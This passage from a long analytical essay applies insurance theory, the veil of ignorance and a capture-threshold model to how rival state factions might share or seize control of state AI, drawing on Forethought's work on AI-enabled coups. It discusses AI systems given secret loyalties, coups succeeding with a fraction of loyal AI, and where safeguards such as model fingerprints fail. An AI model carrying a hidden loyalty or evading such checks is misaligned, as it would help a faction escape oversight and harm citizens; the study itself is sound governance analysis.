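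*Politicized Justice in Emerging Democracies* (2012) tests the idea on Russia and Ukraine, where disputes over who could stand for parliament often went to court. In both countries, 18% of the winners in single-member districts were involved in lawsuits over candidate registration. The book uses about 1,000 lower-court decisions from 1998 to 2004, including registration disputes and defamation suits against the media. Politics influenced judges in both countries, but incumbents in Ukraine, where elections were more competitive, put more pressure on the courts and won more favourable rulings.

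Comparing Russia and Ukraine can't settle the matter, since the two countries differ in many other ways. Russian judges may also have looked more independent because the government had less need of them. That would still fit Popova's argument, but it would mean a court can appear independent for years because nobody powerful has needed to control it. A council could appear independent in its first few years for the same reason.

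Aydın (2013), in *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes*, looked for this pattern in 97 countries with contested elections, using averages for 2000 to 2008. She measured competition by the gap in seats between the two largest parties, much as Ginsburg did. She measured independence with a survey in which experts rated, from 0 to 10, how free judges in their own country were from political influence. She also scored each country from 0 to 1 on freedoms such as expression and association, to separate developing democracies from advanced ones.

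She then compared two hypothetical countries that differed only in this democracy score. As competition went from its lowest to its highest level, predicted independence rose from about 4 to 7 in the advanced democracy (score 0.9) and fell from about 6 to 2 in the developing one (score 0.2).

The decline is large, but it applies to only some developing democracies. Competition had a clearly negative effect only where the democracy score was below about 0.3, and a clearly positive one only above 0.8. Most countries in the sample scored high on both competition and democracy, so the more extreme predictions rest on few cases. Cameroon, which scored 0, counts as a democracy here only because it holds contested elections. Aydın acknowledges that expert opinions may be biased and that she can't rule out reverse causation.

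In one of her examples, opposition deputies in Ecuador tried and failed to impeach President Lucio Gutiérrez in 2004. He accused the Supreme Court of loyalty to his opponents, and he and his allies in Congress replaced 27 of its 31 judges. The new judges dropped corruption charges against two former presidents, crowds protested, and Congress removed Gutiérrez anyway. He had chosen to take over the court while in obvious danger of losing power, which is when, according to insurance theory, leaders should favor independent courts.

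Aydın thinks fear of the public is the main thing that stops other leaders from doing the same. This fear works only if voters find out about the interference, trust the courts enough to care, and can punish the government. All of this is less likely where the government controls the media and people are used to political judges. Constitutional protections for judges didn't seem to make up for it, since they had no significant relationship with how independent judges were in practice. Secret changes to an AI system would be much harder for the public to notice than the replacement of 27 judges.

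The two sets of findings are less contradictory than they look. Suppose a president has a 40% chance of losing power, and losing it would do him 100 units of harm. An independent court that halved the harm would prevent 20 units on average. A court he controlled could disqualify his main rival, and if that cut his chance of losing to 10%, it would prevent 30 units on average. Leaving aside the drawbacks of living with an independent court and the harm from a public backlash, he should take control of the court. If losing power became twice as harmful, both figures would double and he would still prefer the court he controlled. So leaders in danger want whichever kind of court protects them better, and danger alone doesn't make them want an independent one. Their preference depends on how much a captured court could do to keep them in office.

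### Factions that do not face elections

The army command and the interior ministry do not run for office, and the president's circle may not face an election it could lose. Evidence from autocracies should therefore be more relevant to them than evidence from Italy.

Researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. Epperly argues in his dissertation, *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Non-Democracies* (2012), that competition matters more for courts in autocracies, and he published an article on the same subject in 2017. In *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence*, Gibler, Randazzo and Reid agree with research suggesting that insurance theory is not an adequate explanation until a state democratises.

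The greater danger of losing office can make a captured court more attractive as well as an independent one, as the example of the 40% president shows. Epperly's argument also depends on some electoral competition, so it applies to the many autocracies that hold contested elections but has little bearing on a succession that generals and ministers settle among themselves.

In an essay on Russia for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Popova expects that if Vladimir Putin's regime weakens, politicians will use the courts more against both dissidents and competitors inside the ruling coalition. This is a forecast, not a finding, but it conflicts with insurance theory, according to which rival factions should be most interested in a neutral court at such a time, when nobody knows who will win.

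The Indonesian military is a more hopeful example. It had 38 appointed seats in parliament, so it didn't need to win elections, and it had opposed a constitutional court. According to Dramanda, it then reportedly persuaded the assembly's leaders to put a ban on retroactive prosecution into the constitution. The ban would protect officers from trials for abuses under Suharto, and a court that could review laws made that protection stronger. Butt and his colleague Tim Lindsey say there isn't enough evidence that the military was behind the clause. If it was, an armed faction with no voters of its own came to see some value in constitutional limits. But it wanted to protect its members from prosecution, which is very different from agreeing to let a collective body command its weapons.

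Even this kind of protection helps only if the next government works through the law. A ban on retroactive trials does not protect a general whose rivals would kill him without a trial. Epperly and Zeng's measure reflects this limit, since it assigns a demand of zero to any leader whose opponents hold no seats in the legislature. The president in the three-faction state could have no opponents in the legislature and still have good reason to fear the army.

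## Bargaining before anyone knows who will rule

In insurance theory, a faction has some idea of its chances, and fear of losing can lead it either to create a neutral body or to take one over. Another tradition in political theory starts with people who know much less about their future. If they can't tell which rules will favour them, they can't slant the rules their own way, so even selfish people have reason to choose fair ones.

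### Choosing without knowing who you are

The philosopher John Rawls coined the phrase *veil of ignorance* for a hypothetical situation where people choose rules without knowing who they will be under them. According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, Rawls's choosers do not know anyone's social status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education or psychological dispositions, including their own. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a similar choice, in which each person assumes they are equally likely to end up in anyone's position.

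Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose. Suppose the president, the army commander and the interior minister must decide who commands state AI without knowing which faction each of them will belong to or how strong it will be. The figures below are invented and measure utility, meaning how good an outcome is for the person experiencing it.

| Who commands state AI | Strongest faction | Middle faction | Weakest faction | Average | Worst case |
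|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever holds office | 90 | 21 | 9 | 40 | 9 |
| A council | 40 | 35 | 30 | 35 | 30 |

*Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) summarises both ways of choosing. Harsanyi's chooser takes the option with the highest average utility, so the officeholder gets the systems. Rawls expected people to use *maximin*, which means choosing the option with the best worst outcome. The worst outcome is 30 under the council and 9 under the officeholder, so they would choose the council. Rawls derived his *difference principle* from maximin. Under this principle, inequalities are acceptable only if they make the worst-off people as well off as possible.

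Maximin can give strange results. If command by the officeholder produced 90, 80 and 29, Rawls's chooser would still take the council, giving up a great deal in two positions to gain one unit in the third. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* questions whether Rawls's psychological assumptions hold for rational people in general. Gustafsson rejects Rawls's conclusion in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*.

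For state AI, the disagreement may not matter much. If the weakest faction faced prison and its payoff fell from 9 to −21, the average under the officeholder would drop to 30, and Harsanyi's chooser would prefer the council too. Vermeule thinks constitutional designers can leave the dispute open, because real rules aim to stop only crude abuses that any idea of impartiality condemns. One of his examples is punishing political enemies for acts that were legal at the time.

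### Knowing who you are but not what the rule will do

A general bargaining over rules knows that he is a general. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), and later Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan, in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), relied on a weaker kind of ignorance. Behind their *veil of uncertainty*, people know who they are but cannot foresee how a rule will affect them, because it applies broadly and will stay in force for a long time.

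Vermeule explains the difference with two people, A and B. Rawls's chooser knows what a rule will do to A and B, but not which of them she will be. A real legislator knows that she is A, but may not know whether A or B will gain more from the rule. For example, a merchant who helps write contract law expects to be the buyer in some deals and the seller in others, so she has little reason to favour either.

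Delegates to the 1787 US Constitutional Convention made this argument to one another. George Mason told his rich colleagues to protect the rights of the poor, because within a few years their descendants would be spread through the lowest classes. Gouverneur Morris asked why delegates fought so hard for their home states when none of them knew where they or their children would live the next year.

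Vermeule reports that delegates from large and small states often pursued their short-term interests despite their uncertainty about the future, and settled the major questions partly by open bargaining. They knew how many people lived in Virginia and in Delaware, even though they could not foresee where their grandchildren would live. The three factions are in a similar position, since they know today's troop numbers and budgets much better than they can predict the state of the country in ten years.

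### Two tests that separate the veil from insurance

The insurance argument works even when factions know their odds of ruling and those odds are unequal, because under Ginsburg's inequality a faction only has to compare its expected loss with the burden of the council. The veil argument also requires that no faction can tell which rule favours it.

Suppose the interior ministry knows that it is the weakest of the three and has a 10% chance of leading the next government. It has a strong reason to want insurance, but it is not behind a veil, because it can see that a veto for every member would help it and that votes weighted by budget would hurt it. It will therefore argue for the veto, and the other factions will know why. Its weakness makes it want a council, but doesn't make it impartial about the council's rules or give the army a reason to agree.

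Uncertainty about future power can give a faction reason to judge one clause of an agreement on its merits, but not another. Suppose an army command knows it will still be an army in ten years, but not whether it will be strong or weak. If the factions discuss a rule that lets any two council members suspend an AI system, the army can't tell whether it will usually be one of the two or the member they outvote, so it has reason to judge the rule on its merits. But a rule that puts all drones under the general staff benefits the army whether it is strong or weak, so the army will support it.

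Even a rule that treats everyone alike on paper can reveal who will lose by it. A rule that "no member may use armed systems against another member" takes much more from the army and the ministry than from the president's circle, which has no armed systems to give up. The veil is therefore most likely to help with procedure, such as how the council votes and how members appeal, and least likely to help with who commands which weapons.

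### Why an even balance is not enough

The political scientist Adam Przeworski considered a similar problem in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), which deals with countries where an authoritarian regime has collapsed. Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes that carries a warning about their accuracy, summarises his argument as three cases. If everyone knows that one side is stronger, the new rules favour that side. If everyone knows that the sides are evenly matched, civil war may follow, so the sides often set up a provisional democracy that may not last. If nobody knows who is stronger, the sides adopt a constitution with many checks and balances, which is the most stable outcome.

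The danger between evenly matched rivals, who might seem ideal partners for a fair deal, plausibly arises because factions that know their strength also know their interests. If the army and the ministry are equally strong and expect to stay that way, each can work out which rules it needs, and neither has to give in. An even chance of winning is therefore a poor sign that a veil exists, since a veil requires the factions to be unsure of their own future strength.

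*A Politics of Institutional Choice* (1997) offers some support for this. It examines how much power 24 post-communist countries gave their presidents, and explains the differences by the bargaining power of the favourite in the coming election and by how uncertain the result was. This fits Przeworski's distinction between known and unknown strength. But those politicians were all preparing for an election, and the three factions may not be.

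The regime in the three-faction state has not collapsed either. Przeworski treats the case in which rulers negotiate their way out of power separately. Moderates in the opposition may then accept a limited democracy that protects reformers inside the regime, for example by leaving the military independent of civilian control. Such guarantees are unstable because a later democratic government can cancel them. The military knows this, so the more democratic the new system is, the greater the risk of an immediate coup. An army command with a protected seat on the AI council would likewise worry that a future president might abolish the seat.

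### How to make a real veil thicker

Constitutional designers can also create uncertainty. Vermeule uses the term *veil rule* for a rule that curbs self-interest by leaving decision-makers unsure who will benefit. An example is a blind trust for an official who regulates the stock market. She does not know which shares she owns, so she can't choose regulations to raise their price.

General wording is one of the main ways to keep lawmakers unsure whom a law will affect. Vermeule imagines a law that imposes the death penalty on anyone named Vermeule who steals. Legislators with other names could pass it safely, whereas a law against all thieves might one day apply to them or their friends. The law must also cover only future acts, because legislators would already know whether they or their allies were guilty of past thefts. The council's agreement could likewise cover "any armed AI system"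 instead of naming the ministry's patrols, and apply only to orders that officials give after the factions sign it.

Designers can also make decisions last, as Buchanan and his co-authors suggested. If Republican senators expect their reasons for removing a Democratic president to become a precedent, they should avoid reasons that Democrats could later use against a Republican. Vermeule doubts this restrains people much, because they care more about the near future. Suppose a faction values each year 20% less than the one before. A rule by which it gains 10 units now and loses 40 in ten years seems worthwhile, because the faction values that later loss at only about 4 units today.

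Delaying when rules take effect deals with this problem by removing the short-term gain. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election to the House of Representatives. A member who isn't sure of keeping her seat can't tell whether a pay rise would go to her or to a rival. The three factions could similarly agree that the council's rules will start with the next president, whoever that is. But delay suits state AI less well than it suits pay, because state AI would have no agreed rules until then and a faction could attempt capture in the meantime.

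A lottery would be the most direct way to keep factions uncertain about their future power. American courts use random selection for juries and panels of judges, but the US constitution hardly uses it. The factions could draw lots each year to decide which of them appoints the engineers who inspect the AI systems. A faction planning to tamper with the systems could then not count on having friendly inspectors that year.

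All these devices depend on how people later read the rules. When the US Supreme Court decided the 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*, it limited its reasoning to that case, which avoided setting a precedent that could later be used against the majority's own side. A council could do the same by granting the president an exception "for this emergency only". Vermeule adds that people who foresee such evasions have less reason to restrain themselves today, since their opponents will get around the precedent anyway.

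A thicker veil of ignorance helps keep decision-makers impartial, but it can also make their decisions worse. This is a particular problem for state AI, because factions that write rules before anyone knows what the systems can do will probably write vague ones. A future winner could more easily interpret such rules in his own favour.

### An experiment with an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people choose differently when they don't know their own position. The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and kept 2,101 after excluding those who failed comprehension questions.

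Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus. The other three members were computer bots, though in most of the studies participants thought they were human. Some members had fields full of trees and others had sparse ones. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the rich fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Participants in the control group knew which field they had when they chose, while those behind the veil did not.

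| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, described in words and charts | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) | .003 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the basic version | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) | .002 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with a moving avatar | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) | .036 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) | .049 |
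| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" only | No significant effect | .21 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged behind the veil with the odds in the control group. If half the control group made that choice, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% did so behind the veil. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates. The small ones have wide intervals, so 9.3 is probably too high. The effect was not significant when the principles were presented without descriptions, which suggests that the wording affects people's choices as well as the veil.

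Most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, as Rawls predicted. But they had only two options, and Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier experiments found support for mixed principles, which guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total.

The researchers then gave each participant a new random position and asked which principle they would choose for a hypothetical further round. Some people had chosen to help the disadvantaged, had received that help, and would now do better under the other principle. Among these people in the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of the control group. This comparison probably overstates the veil's effect, because the control participants had known they were disadvantaged when they voted to help the disadvantaged, and many of them may have been acting out of self-interest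 from the start. About a third of those who had chosen behind the veil also abandoned their principle, when keeping it would have cost them a bonus of at most £1.50.

The reasons participants gave suggest that the veil may work less well for the three factions. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness explained about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk explained 6.5%. If the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness, it may have little effect on a general whose main concern is to avoid arrest.

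The experiments can't show how elites would behave, partly because the stakes were small. In the first three studies, all the participants lived in Britain. Each one chose alone and anonymously, with no rival who could refuse the deal or threaten to fight. The experimenters assigned positions at random, whereas factions know a lot about their own resources. Nobody could seize the assistant, and it always followed the chosen principle. The results are therefore much better evidence about Rawls's veil of ignorance than about the partial veil behind which factions would bargain.

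### Why agreement may be easier early

In practice, uncertainty about whom a rule will favor can disappear. In 1886 Senator Sherman recommended a bill on counting presidential votes because it came at the start of an administration, "when no party advantage can be derived from our decision." After a contested election, everyone can see which candidate a rule would help.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans. They suggest that the United States and China could in principle make a binding agreement that whichever country builds it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might sign now, because a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance of all of it. After the race, the winner would have no incentive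 to share, because it would be choosing between 20% and 100%.

This argument appears under the heading "Veil of ignorance", but it is closer to an argument for insurance, since each side knows its odds. A guaranteed 20% share of control and a 20% chance of full control are equal on average, so only a risk-averse side would prefer the guarantee. The example also covers only a side with a 20% chance. A side that thought its chance was 80% would want a much larger guaranteed share.

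MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument about power within a country. They say almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no individual or small group should be able to take complete control of the government. But they argue that as it becomes clearer who could gain enormous power from AI, those people will do more to keep and extend it, and restrictions will come too late. In Przeworski's terms, the factions' relative strength would go from unknown to known and unequal as AI progresses. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't test the argument on past cases, but the Christian Democrats' delay of Italy's constitutional court fits part of it.

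Rival elites may have less time to bargain than it seems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people could use AI of intermediate capability to entrench their control over a country before superintelligence exists. They also point out that new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that better AI wouldn't necessarily speed this up much.

Progress in AI won't always make the winner clearer, though. If the army's supplier has the best models one year and the ministry's has them the next, both the army and the ministry may become less sure of their prospects for a while. The leaders of an AI company, or a general with access to its unreleased models, could also learn that their faction is ahead while everyone else still thinks the contest is open. That faction could then stall the talks or accept only rules that preserve its advantage, and the others might mistake this for ordinary caution.

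Factions can also bargain too early. While state AI mostly helps with office work, they may sign an agreement because they think little depends on it, and then not bother to build the means of checking compliance. To avoid this, they could settle the procedures early, including how the council votes and who may change the systems' instructions, and add technical rules as the systems develop. The factions would know more about their prospects when they negotiated the later rules, but they would have chosen the voting procedure before any of them could tell whom it would help.

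## When a faction prefers shared control of AI

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups argues that all leaders, even those best placed to seize a state, have an interest in preventing a coup, because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to take over. If they agree behind this veil of ignorance that no small group should be able to seize power, they can keep each other in check later. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, makes the same case in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*. He says that no small group has complete control at present, so people who know which steps lead to it can together stop anyone who takes them.

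The report gives this argument only a few sentences, as a reason to hope its proposed safeguards would help. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about superintelligence, it treats shared control as insurance, and it requires only that the factions be unsure which of them would win.

The argument applies to the three factions only if four conditions are met. Each faction must be unsure of winning a contest for state AI, losing must be much worse than sharing, and the disadvantages of sharing must not be too great. The agreement must also hold once one faction is strong enough to break it, which is a separate and harder problem.

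### The capture threshold

Suppose a faction must either join the council or attempt capture. Let *W* be the value to it of sole control of state AI, *S* the value of its share under the council, and *L* the value of living under a rival who has won. The contest costs the faction *c* whether it wins or loses, and its chance of winning is *p*. Capture then pays, on average, when

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *c* > *S*

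which is the same as

*p* > (*S* − *L* + *c*) / (*W* − *L*)

The right-hand side is the *capture threshold*, the probability of winning above which a faction does better by attempting capture than by sharing control. Ginsburg's inequality compares only the benefits and burdens of having a court, while this one also includes what a faction could gain by taking over the systems itself.

In an invented example, sole control is worth 100 to a faction, defeat is worth −50, and the contest subtracts 10 whether the faction wins or loses. An equal third of 100 is about 33, but the council's rules might make the systems slightly less useful to each faction and reduce its share to 30. The difference of about 3 is the premium. The threshold chance of winning is then (30 + 50 + 10) / (100 + 50), or 0.60. Three equal factions each have a one-in-three chance, well below the threshold. Attempting capture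 would be worth −10 on average to each, compared with 30 under the council, so all three should share.

### How likely is any one conspirator to win?

On the forum where Forethought posted a summary of its report, one reader imagined a cynical leader who takes the danger of a coup seriously and responds by installing his own allies to supervise the AI companies, so that any coup would at least come from his side. Someone replied, conceding that fear of the other side can make people want more power themselves, but arguing that only one person or a small, tight group can succeed and "The chance that that's you is tiny." Because allies can also fall out, this person thought it better to team up with everyone else and prevent the coup. The first reader agreed but doubted that leaders see it this way, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept supporting dictators of very doubtful loyalty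 during the Cold War.

"Tiny" is right for most people who might join a conspiracy, but not for the heads of three factions when one of them may well win. The argument is stronger inside each faction. Suppose the army has a 70% chance of winning, above the threshold of 0.60. A deputy commander knows that a victorious general could replace his closest allies with AI, and thinks there is a 50% chance he would be replaced. If being discarded is as bad for him as losing to the ministry, his own chance of winning is only 35%, and he should prefer the council. The general may therefore want capture while many of his officers have good reason to oppose it. Their opposition matters only until AI can fully replace people in the government and the military, a change that Davidson called a "phase shift" on the Future of Life Institute Podcast.

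The general's 70% would also be hard to estimate, because military strength is a poor guide to who wins a coup. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that coups succeed when soldiers come to expect them to, since nobody wants to fight fellow soldiers or end up on the losing side. Plotters with a tenth of the army might storm key buildings, announce on the radio that senior generals support them, and win because other units can't safely find out what everyone else thinks. Davidson suggests that a plotter could likewise succeed with the secret loyalty of 10% of AI systems if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

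This makes strong factions less likely to win than their size suggests, and weak ones more likely. At a threshold of 0.60, that should help the council, because at most one faction can really have a better than 60% chance, and if small forces can beat large ones, perhaps none does. But if the threshold were below one third, evening out the odds would hurt the council by bringing all three factions above it.

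Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". He reached it by assigning around 40% to each of a couple of uncertain steps, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the technical plan working. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, since the attempt could come from a company or from the government. The 10% includes the chance that nobody tries, so it can't be used as *p* for a faction that has decided to try. But if it is roughly right, it supports the reply on the forum, because any one American leader's chance of becoming the ruler must be smaller.

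The odds also depend on safeguards. Forethought expects many would-be usurpers to be opportunists who act only if they happen to get an easy chance. Safeguards that a determined leader could eventually remove might therefore still prevent most attempts, by lowering *p* or raising *c*. If *c* were 40 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 0.60 to 0.80.

### Higher stakes do not always favour sharing

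The winner of an ordinary coup still has to deal with the rest of society. AXRP's interview with Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military regime met such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic government. The losers can also recover. In Venezuela, Davidson says, opponents briefly jailed the head of state, who then won re-election and became an autocrat.

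If AI could replace uncooperative workers and officials, the winning faction would need to compromise less, and the losers would have fewer ways to regain power. The losers might also be treated worse, since pervasive surveillance and cheap data processing could, in Forethought's view, allow a government to prosecute its political enemies on an unprecedented scale.

It is tempting to conclude that such high stakes would make everyone cautious. Whether they would depends on which stakes rise. These figures are illustrations, like the earlier ones:

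| Change | *W* | *S* | *L* | *c* | Capture threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | −50 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Prize and share ten times as valuable | 1,000 | 300 | −50 | 10 | 0.34 |
| Loss ten times as bad | 100 | 30 | −500 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Prize, share and loss all ten times as large | 1,000 | 300 | −500 | 10 | 0.54 |

A faction needs to be almost sure of winning before it attempts capture if only the loss grows. But when the prize and the share grow, a loss of 50 is small compared with a prize of 1,000, and the threshold for attempting capture falls almost to one in three, the chance each faction would have if all three were equal. A faction with a slight lead would then attempt capture, and two of the three could be above the threshold at once.

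If the prize, the share and the loss all grow tenfold while the cost of the contest stays at 10, the threshold falls only from 0.60 to 0.54, because the cost is now small relative to the other values. If the cost grew tenfold too, the threshold would stay at 0.60. A faction's choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of these four values. AI probably raises both the prize and the loss, and nobody knows which would rise faster for a real army or ministry.

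The same disagreement arises in discussions of rivalry between states. *Freeing Thucydides*, an online essay, points out that because conflict harms both sides, there is almost always some deal they would both prefer to fighting, even if one is nearly certain to win. It predicts that powerful AI will raise the stakes and so increase the pressure to negotiate. A reader objected that higher stakes could instead make the prospect of losing intolerable and lead to disaster. In the model, a worse loss makes sharing more attractive, so disaster would require some other condition, such as factions that are terrified of losing but don't trust the deal.

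The essay allows one exception to its claim about deals. Two sides that value each other's losses for their own sake may have no deal that both prefer to fighting, because the destruction is no longer bad for both of them. A milder version of this could affect the three factions. If the generals hated the minister so much that a council with him on it was worth nothing to them, *S* would be 0 and their threshold would fall to 0.40.

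Sole control could also be worth far more than the factions' shares added together. Davidson thinks a dictator of the country with the best AI could force its companies to charge the rest of the world extortionate prices. At present, competition between American companies lowers prices, and many powerful groups in the United States are committed to trade or have friendly views of other countries. If opportunities abroad made sole control worth 300 while a share stayed at 30, the threshold would be 90/350, or about 0.26. Three equal factions would then all do better on average by gambling on sole control, although each would be twice as likely to lose as to win.

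In that case none of the factions wants the council, even though each is as unsure of winning as Forethought's argument could require and losing is much worse than sharing. The problem is probably limited to countries at or near the front of AI development, because a dictator elsewhere would not have AI that he could charge the world to use.

### How much power is enough?

The values in the model measure how much an outcome matters to a faction, so they depend on its appetite for power and risk. For example, ten times as many drones may not be ten times as good for the person who commands them.

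Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example involving the United States and China, and adds that the reasoning could apply to groups and individuals. If the two countries don't make a deal, one gains such a large lead that it ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. If they do, each can have 5,000. Forethought assumes that both countries value resources logarithmically, so a rise from 10 units to 100 matters as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000.

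Winning is then worth log₁₀(10,000) = 4, losing is worth 0, and half the resources are worth about 3.7. The example includes no separate losses from conflict, so the threshold is 3.7/4, or about 92%. Both sides prefer an even split as long as each has between an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. With three factions and equal thirds, the same assumptions give a threshold of about 88%.

If value instead rises in proportion to resources, half of the total is worth half as much as all of it, and a side should refuse an even split as soon as it thinks its chance of winning everything is better than 50%. With three factions, each should refuse an equal third once its chance passes one in three. The hopeful result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that leaders care much less about each additional unit of power than the one before.

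A secure seat on the council gives a minister most of what he wants if he mainly wants to stay alive, keep his position and protect his staff. Suppose he values his share at 90, sole control at 100 and losing at −50, and a contest lowers his payoff by 10 whether he wins or loses. His threshold, the probability of winning at which he would do as well by fighting as by sharing, is then 1, so even certain victory would leave him no better off than sharing.

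A leader with a mission is harder to satisfy. Forethought notes that a person with impartial moral aims may value resources more linearly, presumably because twice the resources can do about twice the good. A general who believes he must save the country might therefore gamble at odds that a merely corrupt one would refuse.

Many leaders also seem to want more power than they have. In his AXRP interview, Davidson says it is quite likely that the heads of AI companies will try to increase their power at the margin, and he accuses Elon Musk of altering the instructions of the chatbot Grok to promote political views he likes. But people who take extra power when the risk is low won't necessarily risk prison for it, and Davidson thinks these executives may be unwilling to do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty.

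A faction too strong to accept an equal share may still accept a larger one. In Forethought's example, some deal is better for both sides whenever neither is certain to win. If the United States had a 99% chance of winning, it would insist on about 91% of the resources, and China would settle for as little as 0.01%.

The gains from a deal shrink as the odds of winning the race become more lopsided. Forethought calculates these gains by taking the smallest guaranteed amount each side would accept instead of racing, then subtracting both amounts from the total. At even odds, each side would accept anything over 100 of the 10,000 units, so the gains are 9,800 units, or 98% of the total. They fall to 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, 37% at 95% and 9% at 99%.

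This gives the sides a reason to settle early. Suppose the odds are even today, but in a year one side will be a 90% favourite. Whichever side that is, the expected surplus will then be only 60%. Waiting lowers the expected surplus from any starting odds, because the surplus falls more when the odds move further apart than it rises when they move closer by the same amount. A favourite may still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it a bigger share of today's larger surplus. Forethought's reasoning assumes that both sides agree on the odds and update them sensibly, which rival factions may not do.

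Command over weapons is also harder to divide than resources. An army with 91% of the council's votes controls the drones, and the council is a formality. To win over a strong army without giving it command, the president's circle and the ministry would have to offer something else, such as a bigger budget, senior posts or immunity from prosecution. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post about Forethought's paper, suggests that instead of dividing resources, the United States and China could build a single superintelligent AI with aims that both accept. That is closer to what the three factions would be doing. The commenter admits that the idea is far outside mainstream politics, but doesn't think it is much less feasible than a deal to share resources.

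### What sharing control costs

The most obvious drawback of shared control in a fight is that decisions are slower, because orders have to pass through several officers or wait for several people to approve them. An enemy whose drones answer to one commander might act sooner. Forethought suggests that bigger changes of objective could need more approvals, so the most important orders might be the slowest.

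Shared control could also make the systems less capable. Forethought says it is difficult to write rules that reliably prevent coups without making AI less useful for legitimate work. For example, an AI system that refused to look for weaknesses in military software could not help engineers repair them. Researchers who study how to detect secret loyalties may need to create some for testing. Forethought proposes allowing such work but logging and reviewing it, or requiring several people to approve it, which takes staff time and delays projects.

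Guarding against a dishonest supplier also has drawbacks. The factions would have to buy systems from several companies, even if one company's were clearly the best. Davidson suggests in an AXRP interview that one company's AI could control a military robot while another's could shut it down. The state would have to pay for both systems and accept the risk that the second would shut down the robot by mistake during a battle.

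Some factions would lose more than others. One of Forethought's more speculative ideas is to forbid AI weapons from firing on citizens at home, so that only human troops could deal with a domestic uprising. This rule would hardly affect an army that mostly plans for foreign wars, but it could take away much of what the interior ministry wanted from its systems. If the ministry's share fell from 30 to 15 as a result, its threshold would fall from 0.60 to 0.50, while the army's would stay about the same.

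With the original numbers, attempting capture is worth −10 on average to a faction with a one-in-three chance. It should therefore prefer the council even if the rules reduced the value of its share from 33 to just above −10, a premium of about 43. If sole control is worth 1,000 and the harm from losing and from the contest itself stays the same, the most it should accept is still about 43, but that is now only 13% of its share's value of 333 before the premium. Rules that made the systems 20% less valuable would then be enough to make all three factions prefer the gamble. As the prize grows, the premium must be a smaller fraction of each share's value for the factions to keep preferring the council.

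Rivalry with other states makes sharing control more difficult. Forethought expects that AI researchers, far more numerous and capable than today's human researchers, will speed up military technology and increase the pressure to deploy new weapons before an enemy does. The army command could then dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative and argue, perhaps correctly, that waiting for the council's approval would lose the war.

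But a foreign threat can also make capture more dangerous. If the army and the ministry fought over the drones, they could leave the border undefended, and the winner might inherit a country that was losing a war. Foreign rivalry therefore raises both what a faction could gain from a contest and what it could lose. It helps the council when a struggle at home would do more damage than slower weapons, but hurts it when one faction thinks it could take over quickly and quietly.

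How much the safeguards slow people down also affects how long the rules would last. Forethought argues that a leader can more easily remove a safeguard that slows everyone down, because he can justify the removal as a gain in efficiency. It therefore recommends developing protections in advance that cause little delay. One is a digital fingerprint, which engineers make as soon as they finish training a model and store in several safe places. Inspectors can later check whether the model still matches it. This hardly slows the system, so a president would struggle to find an innocent reason for abolishing it. But the fingerprint reveals only changes made after training, so a model that already had a secret loyalty would always pass the check.

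## Whether the winner would keep the agreement

A faction that joins the council today can change its mind later. Suppose the army signs when it has a one-in-three chance of winning sole control of state AI. In the first invented example of the capture threshold, fighting is better for the army than sharing only if its chance exceeds 60%. Three years later, its supplier has the best models and its chance has risen to 80%, so it does better by breaking the agreement. The president's circle and the ministry could have foreseen this when they signed, and nobody outside the state will make the army keep the agreement.

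The council therefore has to be a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that each party keeps because breaking it would leave that party worse off. In a democracy, the winning party has reason to restrain itself because it may lose the next election. A dictator has reason to keep his promises if his allies can remove him. AI could weaken both reasons, but it might also give the factions a new way to enforce the agreement on one another.

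### Restraint between rivals who take turns

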